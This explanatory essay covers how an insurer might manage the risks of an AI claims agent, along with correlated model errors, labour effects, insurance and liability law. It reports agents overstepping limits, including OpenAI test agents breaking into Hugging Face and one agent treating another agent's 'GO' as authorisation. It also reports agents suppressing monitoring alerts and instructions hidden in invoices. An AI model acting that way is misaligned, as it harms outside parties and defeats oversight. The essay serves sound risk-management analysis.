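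Anthropic also recommends having the user approve a short plan before the agent starts, and training models to stop and ask when they are unsure. On the most complex tasks, its model Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of its turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest. These questions let reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases, but an agent will not ask when it is wrong and confident that it is right.

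The insurer could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing 50 false payment requests in with the real ones each month and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 30, approval catches about 60 per cent of such errors, and the risk register should use that figure instead of assuming a human check catches everything. The reviewers need to see the original invoice and the payment system's own data, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

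Approval also has to reach the payment system through a channel that no agent can write to. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused because its task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. It had accepted text from an unauthorised source as an instruction, the same weakness that indirect prompt injection exploits.

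A second model can review requests faster than people can, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. The test was favourable because OpenAI already knew what had happened, and a reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots would do worse. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the insurer's cap, a 30-minute delay would cost at most $100,000.

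With these limits in place, runaway payments are an amplified risk for the insurer. Most of the protection comes from the cap and the restriction on bank accounts, both of which would have made sense for the old claims program.

### When nobody broke in

Suppose the agent overpays 3,000 claims one night because it misinterprets a new type of policy. Whether this counts as a security incident usually determines whether staff preserve the logs, who investigates and whom the firm has to tell.

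The usual American definition of an incident comes from a federal information security law, and NIST's guide to incident response relies on it. The part that Anthropic quotes covers anything that, "without lawful authority", endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. Anthropic told NIST that neither half of this definition fits an authorised agent. The insurer gave its agent authority to pay claims. The harm is that the agent paid the wrong people, while the data may be as secret, accurate and accessible as before. In the salary example, the agent read only documents it had permission to read, so it did not breach confidentiality in the technical sense.

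The guide's examples have the same limitation. All seven begin with "an attacker", and its advice on detection is to look for stolen passwords, malicious software and unusual network traffic. An agent that pursues the wrong goal with valid credentials may produce none of these signs. Anthropic points out that other NIST documents on AI deal with attacks or deliberate misuse, and that each sensibly leaves accidents to some other document. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft raised the same objection.

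The existing definition of an incident leaves a gap, but a narrower one than it may seem. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident under any definition, because OpenAI's agents had no authority to enter another company's servers. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 is harder to classify, because it had valid access but also disrupted live transactions. The same federal law also counts a violation of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies as an incident, so a firm can bring many of these cases within the definition by writing down what its agents may do and for what purpose. Written rules will not cover a harmful act that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic accepts that no definition can settle every case in advance, because the same act may be resourceful in one setting and unwanted in another.

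The insurer could define an incident itself without waiting for NIST to revise its guide. The definition could cover any group of related agent actions that staff would not have approved and that costs more than $10,000 or affects more than 50 claimants, whether or not the agent had permission to take them. Without a threshold, an agent that makes some error in almost 10 per cent of claims would produce more than 500 incidents a day. Reaching the spending cap should also count, even if no money is lost. In each case staff would stop the payments and save the model version, the agent's stored notes and the payment system's log, which the agent has no permission to edit.

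## Counting effects on society

The insurer could go a year without an incident under its own definition and still contribute to serious harm. The definition covers only actions by the agent that staff would not have approved, so it leaves out decisions that staff do approve and that cause damage only because many other firms make them too.

Suppose the claims agent works well enough for the insurer, which used to hire 12 trainees a year, to stop hiring them. Nobody loses a job, and the 12 people who would have been hired each year never find out. If all 100 insurers in the country do the same, 1,200 entry-level jobs a year disappear. Ten years later, the insurer needs experienced people to check its agents' work. It would once have hired them from a competitor, but the competitors stopped training people too. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for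 skills that organisations let decline in this way while they save money by using AI.

That paper treats the loss as a problem for a whole society, which an enterprise framework is poorly suited to record. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should consider its stakeholders, but it measures risk by the effect on its own objectives. Harm to outsiders therefore counts mainly when it could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer. Staff also rate one system at a time, so an effect that is negligible for each system is rated negligible no matter how many firms produce it.

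### A hundred insurers and one model

Failures can add up across firms too. Suppose each of the 100 insurers has an agent that stops working on 1 per cent of days. On average, one agent will be stopped each day, whether or not the failures are related. If the agents are separate systems that fail for unrelated reasons, all 100 will practically never stop on the same day. If they share one model and that model causes the failures, all 100 will stop together on three or four days a year.

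The difference matters because emergency help is limited. Suppose the industry keeps a team that can handle urgent claims for five insurers at once. With separate systems, more than five agents would stop on the same day only about once in five years, and the team would then usually leave one insurer without help. With the shared model, it would leave 95 insurers without help three or four times a year.

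Most real cases fall between these extremes. If *n* firms each fail with probability *p*, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two firms' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures, a measure of how far a typical day departs from the average, is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

For the 100 insurers, this is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 1. It is already 3.3 when ρ is 0.1, because each insurer is weakly correlated with 99 others. Firms that look almost independent in pairs can therefore still have very bad days as a group.

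### Different models, similar mistakes

Renting models from different vendors protects insurers against one vendor's outage, but much less against wrong decisions if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models for shared mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice would give 33 per cent. In a second set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

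Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buyers tend to choose accurate models, so competition between vendors may give them less variety than they would expect from the number of brands.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people would also choose a wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a rough comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. The gap is still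 too wide to dismiss, and asking three models for a forecast was only slightly more informative than asking one.

Shared errors matter most to people who need a second chance. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rank real CVs for real job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If each firm ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, their lists would be identical and 75 per cent would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected.

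A second simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, so 30 people got jobs whichever method the firms used. When all the firms shared one model, successful applicants did better on average, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. But applying to more firms helped less, because a shared model can shut the same people out everywhere. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times likelier to find a job when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Among the simulated markets where firms used models, firms did worst when they all shared one. They did best with the newest models from different companies, because those models' accuracy outweighed their similarity.

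The same applies to insurance. An insurer can rate a wrongful refusal of cover as a minor harm because the customer can go elsewhere. That rating is right only if other insurers would judge the customer differently, which the insurer cannot check from its own records.

### Jobs that nobody was hired for

The United States may have many real cases like the insurer's hypothetical missing trainees. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. According to the article, the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, which is 1.5 million, or 4.5 per cent, fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if that trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen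 by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, with few layoffs. If 300,000 firms each left five posts unfilled, the total would be 1.5 million posts, but no firm would have anything to enter in its risk register.

The shortfall is measured against a trend, so its size depends on that trend. If other causes would have made white-collar employment grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, there would be no gap to explain. The report's researchers themselves name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) had listed automation, including AI, as one of several reasons for the decline.

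The timing also makes it unlikely that AI started the decline. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so firms could not yet have reorganised their work around it. These industries have since produced more with fewer people. This could be because AI is doing some of the work, or because firms had hired too many people and then let the number fall.

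The most suggestive evidence concerns entry-level jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. A general slowdown would not produce that difference. But the industries that use AI most may also have advertised unusually many entry-level jobs in 2021 and 2022, which would raise the average and make an ordinary year look low.

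To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether each hired fewer beginners afterward. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that existing federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the American labour market. AI may well explain part of the 1.5 million, but how much is unknown.

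### Three accounts of where this leads

Writers who study these slow effects disagree about how bad they could become. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, because people and organisations have to change before a better model makes much difference. They also expect many jobs to turn into specifying what AI should do and checking the result.

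AI can be a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still cause harm. They consider job losses, inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust far more important than the danger of an AI that escapes control. These harms come from people using AI for their own ends, as factory owners used machines in the Industrial Revolution. The essay calls them extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

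In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani and restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, but they still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will overcome these limits and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

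*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic about the same slow process. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because companies and governments need their work. If AI does the work, the second source of influence weakens even though nobody has attacked it, and the first may weaken with it. The paper argues that people could permanently lose their influence through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover.

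*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this future with states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens. The paper says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for many public jobs and services. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. The comparison therefore supports the weaker claim that a government's responsiveness depends more on its institutions when it does not need its people's labour.

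A third account, *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), argues that AI could cause several distinct harms that together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, possibly enough to be catastrophic. The main reason is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest and can protect the rich from problems they have the power to solve. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Frequent emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals.

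Two harms that are manageable separately can be unmanageable together. Suppose a regulator can investigate 100 complaints a month. AI-assisted fraud brings 80, and wrongful refusals by insurers' agents bring 60. The regulator could deal with either problem alone, but together they add 40 complaints a month to its backlog.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
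| Normal technology | AI spreads over decades, most slowly where mistakes are costly, and people stay in control | Hospitals, courts or banks hand over consequential decisions within a few years, with little human checking |
| Gradual disempowerment | As AI takes over work, companies and governments respond less to people, who find it ever harder to take decisions back | AI does much more of the work, yet wages and votes keep their influence and organisations readily take tasks back |
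| Interacting harms | Each harm makes the others harder to handle, so the total exceeds the sum | Institutions deal with each new harm faster than the last, or one harm leads to rules that reduce the others |

All of these accounts are compatible with 1.5 million missing jobs, so the labour figures do not help to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor already noted substantial losses among copywriters and translators. Their view gets some support from programming, where a large increase in code has led to a much smaller increase in releases. It is weaker on the kind of decision that this section began with. Slow, careful adoption protects people where a single mistake is serious and someone has to answer for it. But a firm can drop 12 trainees lawfully, at little cost and without a regulator's approval, so nothing comparable slows this down when thousands of firms do it.

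The gradual disempowerment argument is the hardest to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss of control might be too subtle to detect before it has happened. If so, the absence of warning signs is not evidence against the argument, and no one can refute the argument until it has measurable thresholds. Sienicki and Sienicki supply part of a threshold by arguing that permanent disempowerment requires people both to depend on AI and to have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. An organisation can test the second condition directly by trying to take a task back from AI.

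*Who's in Charge* (2026) suggests an earlier stage to watch. Before people compete with AI agents that work alone, they will probably compete with people who use AI. If the people using AI are more efficient but their output reflects their own values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human influence, when people may interrupt that progress. The British regulator opened an investigation of Grok within weeks of the flood of sexualised images, and the EU banned such systems the same year. In that case, though, the victims could see the harm and knew which company had caused it, whereas a person who never received a job offer has no identifiable company to complain about.

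Bales makes the most modest claim, that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He assumes that no single power dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. He deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly, so the paper can't be used to judge how likely they are. In a footnote, he concedes that harms can also offset each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The CrowdStrike outage had a small effect of that kind, since the company now releases its files in stages. The first two steps of the argument are easier to accept than the third, and an organisation can plan for overloaded regulators without deciding whether civilisation is at risk.

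### Earlier software had these effects too

Social media is the obvious precedent, since the programs that choose what people see there were a kind of AI long before chatbots. Critics have blamed these programs for many social problems. Each choice to promote a post is trivial, and any harm comes from billions of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces failed to align the companies' revenue with the public's benefit, and that competition made this worse when TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations.

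If a self-driving car hits someone, people can usually identify the cause, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, so social media companies have felt less pressure and regulators have been slow to act. Harm from some uses of AI will be easy to trace, as with cars, while harm from others will be disputed, as with social media.

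Conventional software can also fail in many places at once. One faulty CrowdStrike file disrupted hospitals and airlines on the same morning, and separately written programs can contain the same fault because programmers find the same cases difficult. AI adds to this risk by making similar judgements in fields such as recruitment and insurance, which used to rely on thousands of different people.

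This supports the view that AI's effects on society are familiar ones on a larger scale. However, the familiar effects were never under control. Enterprise risk registers had no working control for social media's effects on the public, so there is none to extend to AI. This gap in the framework would exist even without AI.

### Who could use which tool

An impact assessment is a written study, made before anyone uses a system, of whom the system could affect and how. The insurer, a vendor or a government department can write one. Most assessments have the same flaw as the register, which is that they cover only one system. It would help to also ask what happens if everyone in the industry does the same. Answering that question takes an hour and raises the count of missing trainees from 12 to 1,200.

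The answer may not change what the insurer does. If each trainee costs $60,000 a year, hiring 12 costs $720,000 a year, and competitors can lure them away once they are trained. An industry can solve this with a training levy that every firm pays, with the money going to the firms that train people. Only an industry body or a government can impose one. Governments also have broader choices about employment. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants the proceeds of AI to pay for jobs in care, education and public services.

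Regulators are well placed to monitor a whole sector because they can see information that no single firm can. An insurance supervisor could require each insurer to report which model it uses, and might discover that 70 out of 100 insurers depend on the same one. It could also send 1,000 invented applications for cover to ten insurers. If each insurer refused 10 per cent for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten would refuse a given applicant would be 1 in 10 billion, so even one such case would suggest a common cause. If all ten used the same model, there would be about 100 such cases. All ten would be right to refuse some applicants, such as a driver with five convictions for drunk driving, so experienced staff would have to review the cases.

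Few authorities do anything like this. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have done little to examine several firms together. The data are often available, because developers give different models the same test questions. National statistics offices could do similar work on employment by linking data on firms' use of AI to data on those firms' hiring.

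Some protections can only be put in place for a whole market. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading, a protection no single trading firm could have installed.

Competition authorities and sector regulators can also limit concentration. If no model could serve more than 25 of the 100 insurers, at least four models would be in use. With four equally reliable models that fail independently, at least one group of 25 would stop on 3.9 per cent of days, but all 100 would stop together only once in 100 million days. An average of one insurer a day would still stop. The limit would reduce shared errors less, for the reasons Kim and colleagues found, and it would push some insurers towards a less accurate model.

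Wider access to powerful models would reduce concentration as well, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it. They acknowledge that it would be dangerous if they are wrong and AI turns out to be very hard to control. Someone who fears that outcome would rather have a few closely supervised developers, which brings back the problem of the shared model. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.)

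The insurer cannot change how many firms depend on its vendor, but it can prepare for a day when the vendor's agents all stop working. If 1 in 20 of its 5,500 daily claims is urgent, and each takes 20 minutes by hand, they need about 92 hours of work, or 12 employees for a day. Those employees must be able to assess a claim without the agent, which gives the insurer a reason of its own to keep training people. It could switch the agent off for one day each quarter and have them do the work, to check that it can still handle the task without the agent.

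## Estimating the loss and deciding who pays

The insurer can work out what a day without its agent would cost, because it knows how many claims arrive and what its employees earn. It has no such figures for a failure that has never happened, but it still has to rate that failure in its risk register, and somebody will have to pay if it occurs.

### How a register rates a disaster

Many registers score each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. Suppose the insurer uses these bands.

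| Score | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 10 years | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10 times a year | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | More than 10 times a year | Over $10 million |

The agent makes 50 small errors a year that cost an average of $20,000 each, or $1 million in total. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives these errors a score of 5 × 2 = 10. The insurer also fears a failure that would cost $2 billion and has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any year. That failure scores 1 × 5 = 5, half as much as the small errors, although it adds $4 million to the expected yearly loss, four times as much as they do.

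The order is wrong partly because the top severity band has no upper limit, so a loss of $2 billion scores the same as one of $20 million. Multiplying the scores is also a mistake, because each band covers amounts about ten times as large as the band below. If the insurer instead adds the scores and extends the severity scale to 7, for losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, the disaster scores 8 and the small errors 7.

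That correction is easy, but the insurer can't use it, or past losses, to check whether 1 in 500 is the right figure. If it is, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.998¹⁰, or 98 per cent. Ten years of records would therefore probably contain about 500 small errors and no disaster, even though the disaster makes up 80 per cent of the expected loss. At 95 per cent confidence, ten years without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about 26 per cent a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster, the insurer would need about 1,500 years of records.

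Conventional software has the same problem. Averaging Knight Capital's smaller trading errors would not have predicted its $460 million loss. Earthquakes are also too rare to estimate from one firm's records, but geologists can date earlier ones over thousands of years. The insurer has no comparable history for a model that its vendor released in March.

### Estimates without a loss record

A scenario is a detailed account of one way a failure could happen. Suppose the agent misreads a common policy clause and underpays one claim in ten for three years, and each new model repeats the mistake. The spending cap doesn't stop it, because the agent is paying too little. The lawyers who sample its letters miss it, because they are looking for false promises. When a court case exposes the fault, the agent has underpaid 600,000 claims by an average of $300, which comes to $180 million. Compensation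 and legal costs of $2,500 for each of those claims add $1.5 billion. Reopening all 6 million claims from those years at $50 each adds $300 million, for a total of about $2 billion.

Most of that cost comes from how long the fault lasts. If an employee checked 50 random payments a month against the policies, the chance that a month's check would miss a fault affecting one claim in ten would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A fault found after one month would cost about $55 million. The insurer can identify this cheap control without estimating how likely the fault is. But a scenario covers only one way a disaster could happen, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is.

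Experts can estimate the missing probability, but with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose five specialists put the yearly chance of a $2 billion failure at 1 in 50, 1 in 200, 1 in 500, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. The median estimate gives an expected loss of $4 million a year. The average of the five gives $11 million, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the highest estimate. The register should therefore record the whole range of expected losses, from $200,000 to $40 million a year.

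The insurer can test its specialists by asking them for 90 per cent ranges on questions with known answers and counting how often the ranges contain the right answer. Specialists who do well on this test may still misjudge AI. Before the biology trial, for example, experts and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices using AI would succeed.

The insurer can limit the severity of a loss without estimating its probability. If it has $1 billion of spare capital, a $2 billion loss would bankrupt it, and it would not be in business for the other 499 years needed to average out the loss. It might decide that no single fault may cost more than $200 million. If underpayments add up at $55 million a month, it would have to find them within about three and a half months, so a monthly check would be enough but a yearly audit would not.

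But a firm that applied such a limit to every imaginable disaster would never use an agent, so someone still has to judge which disasters are credible. The insurer should apply the limit only to losses that threaten its survival, use scenarios to find ways of staying below it, and use the experts' ranges to decide how much to spend on everything else.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Businesses often insure against losses they can't afford. Insurers in turn buy coverage from reinsurers, which have just as much trouble estimating rare AI losses.

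Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. Many of these policies do not mention AI and may cover harm from it because nothing excludes it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, calls this "silent" coverage.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add any of three standard exclusions written by the Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the body behind ISO 31000. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third, *Exclusion* (2025), applies to injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work.

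All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that, under the broadest version, a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate might not be covered for a later claim to which that estimate contributed, even if people did all the other work.

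Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. These are regulatory filings, and an insurer that files in 40 states could account for 40 records, so the count does not measure how many businesses have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed by April.

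The exclusions are poor evidence that insurers have measured the risks of AI and found them unusually high. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers asked for a way to deal with an emerging risk. Joe Lam of Verisk, the Insurance Services Office's parent company, helped write the exclusions and told Jergler that underwriters might refuse to cover some customers without them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

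When the insurer underpays a claim, it causes a financial loss but no injury or damage, so the general liability exclusions matter less to it than to a builder or a hospital. Businesses usually insure against such mistakes with errors and omissions cover, but Trades Coverage found AI exclusions there too.

### New cover for AI failures

Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025. The figure comes from a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurance firm Testudo, as described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Lawsuits grew by 59 per cent in 2023–2024 and by 137 per cent in 2024–2025.

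Growth from a very small base looks dramatic, and the total since 2020 was only a little over 700 cases. Many more people used AI by 2025, so the number of lawsuits per user may have risen much less or even fallen. The figures count filings, not how many cases succeeded or what they cost. About 23 per cent of the cases concerned patents or copyright, and these are of little use in estimating the risks of a claims agent. Testudo also sells insurance against such lawsuits.

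The new policies cover some of what the old ones leave out. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy covers cases where an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or drifts. An agent can do these things with valid credentials, so the policy covers harm that falls outside the usual American definition of a security incident.

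Testudo's policy covers financial losses that a customer's AI causes to others, along with injuries, property damage and leaks of protected information. Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's* gives its maximum as $8.5 million. That would pay for 425 of the insurer's small errors, which the insurer can afford without insurance, but only 0.4 per cent of a $2 billion failure, where it needs the most help.

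Higher coverage limits would be dangerous for insurers. Insurance works best when few customers claim at once, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims together. Insurers also lack good ways to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. The broker Gallagher Re argues in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Insurance Business) that without better evaluation, the market may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. Buyers would then have another reason to choose the same few models.

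Insurance specialists also disagree about how new these risks are. Oliver Brew of the reinsurance broker Lockton Re says AI has a fundamentally different risk profile from conventional software, according to Global Reinsurance. Lockton Re wrote its report on the subject with Armilla AI, which also sells AI cover. Familiar methods are enough for the insurer's small errors, because 50 losses a year soon provide the data to set a price. Brew's claim is more convincing for rare failures, where nobody has that data.

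### Defective products in the EU

The law decides who owes compensation, whether or not anyone has insurance. Under negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that someone was careless. Product liability is stricter, because even a careful maker has to pay for the harm a defective product causes. The EU has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains.

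Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026, and products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or reaches the user over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

When a court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Suppose a hospital buys a program that adjusts drug doses, and the program learns from later patients to give too much. The maker can't avoid liability simply by showing that the program was safe on the day of sale.

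A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker of the dosing program would therefore be liable if it sent out a faulty update or failed to send one needed to fix a dangerous flaw. A substantial modification restarts the usual ten-year time limit on claims.

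Patients still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult when the cause lies in learned weights. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is at least likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

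Makers also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defence. The test is whether the defect could have been discovered, so the defence does not protect a maker merely because it chose not to look. If the maker still controls the product after the sale, knowledge gained after the sale also counts.

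The directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive would not cover the losses from an agent that underpaid 600,000 claims, however defective the agent was.

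The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to revive such rules. A Green lawmaker argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

### California's suit against OpenAI

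On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove ordinary negligence, but much of its argument depends on what OpenAI could have expected.

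OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

That reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the attack harder to call unforeseeable. California's strongest evidence is that an OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, more than a month before the attack. In OpenAI's favour, the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. The outcome may therefore depend on how precisely the court expects OpenAI to have foreseen the attack. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact route, but an agent escaping from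 a test of hacking ability is a fairly obvious danger.

Some of the other evidence proves less about July. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. Only losses of control before July would support the claim that OpenAI should have expected the attack. The same limit applies to OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, which the complaint also cites.

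California wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of related profits. It also wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a large company. A court could reach a much higher figure by counting misleading statements or affected users instead. The order and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI far more.

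The complaint also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the court agrees, developers will have to treat harm to strangers as a cost of testing. The suit is already a reason to include severe failures in a risk register, even if they have never happened, because the lack of a precedent would be a weak defence for a firm whose staff had seen warning signs.

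### When several parties controlled the system

In the insurer's case, the vendor trains the model, the insurer sets its instructions and permissions, and claimants supply the documents it reads. Any of them may contribute to a loss, but the insurer will usually pay first. Gallagher Re found that courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the organisation that uses it responsible for what it produces. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

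Recovering the money from a vendor is difficult. According to Risk & Insurance, standard contracts usually limit the vendor's liability to 12 months of fees and include no performance guarantees. If the insurer pays its vendor $3 million a year, it could recover at most 0.15 per cent of a $2 billion loss. Some companies also pass losses on to their customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan's clients bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes.

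| Loss | Who usually pays first | Where that party might recover the money |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's agent underpays claims | The insurer, which owes the money under its policies | The vendor, up to the limit in the contract |
| A claimant hides instructions in an invoice and collects a false payment | The insurer | The claimant, if anyone can find them and they still have the money |
| A defective dosing program injures a patient in the EU | The maker, or a company that sells the program under its own name | The supplier of a defective component |
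| A developer's agents break into another company during a test | The company they attack | The developer, if a court holds it liable |

Under the EU directive, several companies can each be liable for a patient's whole loss, so the patient can claim from whichever is easiest to reach and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. The patient's own fault can reduce what the maker owes, but the actions of an outsider, such as a hacker who exploits a flaw in the program, do not.

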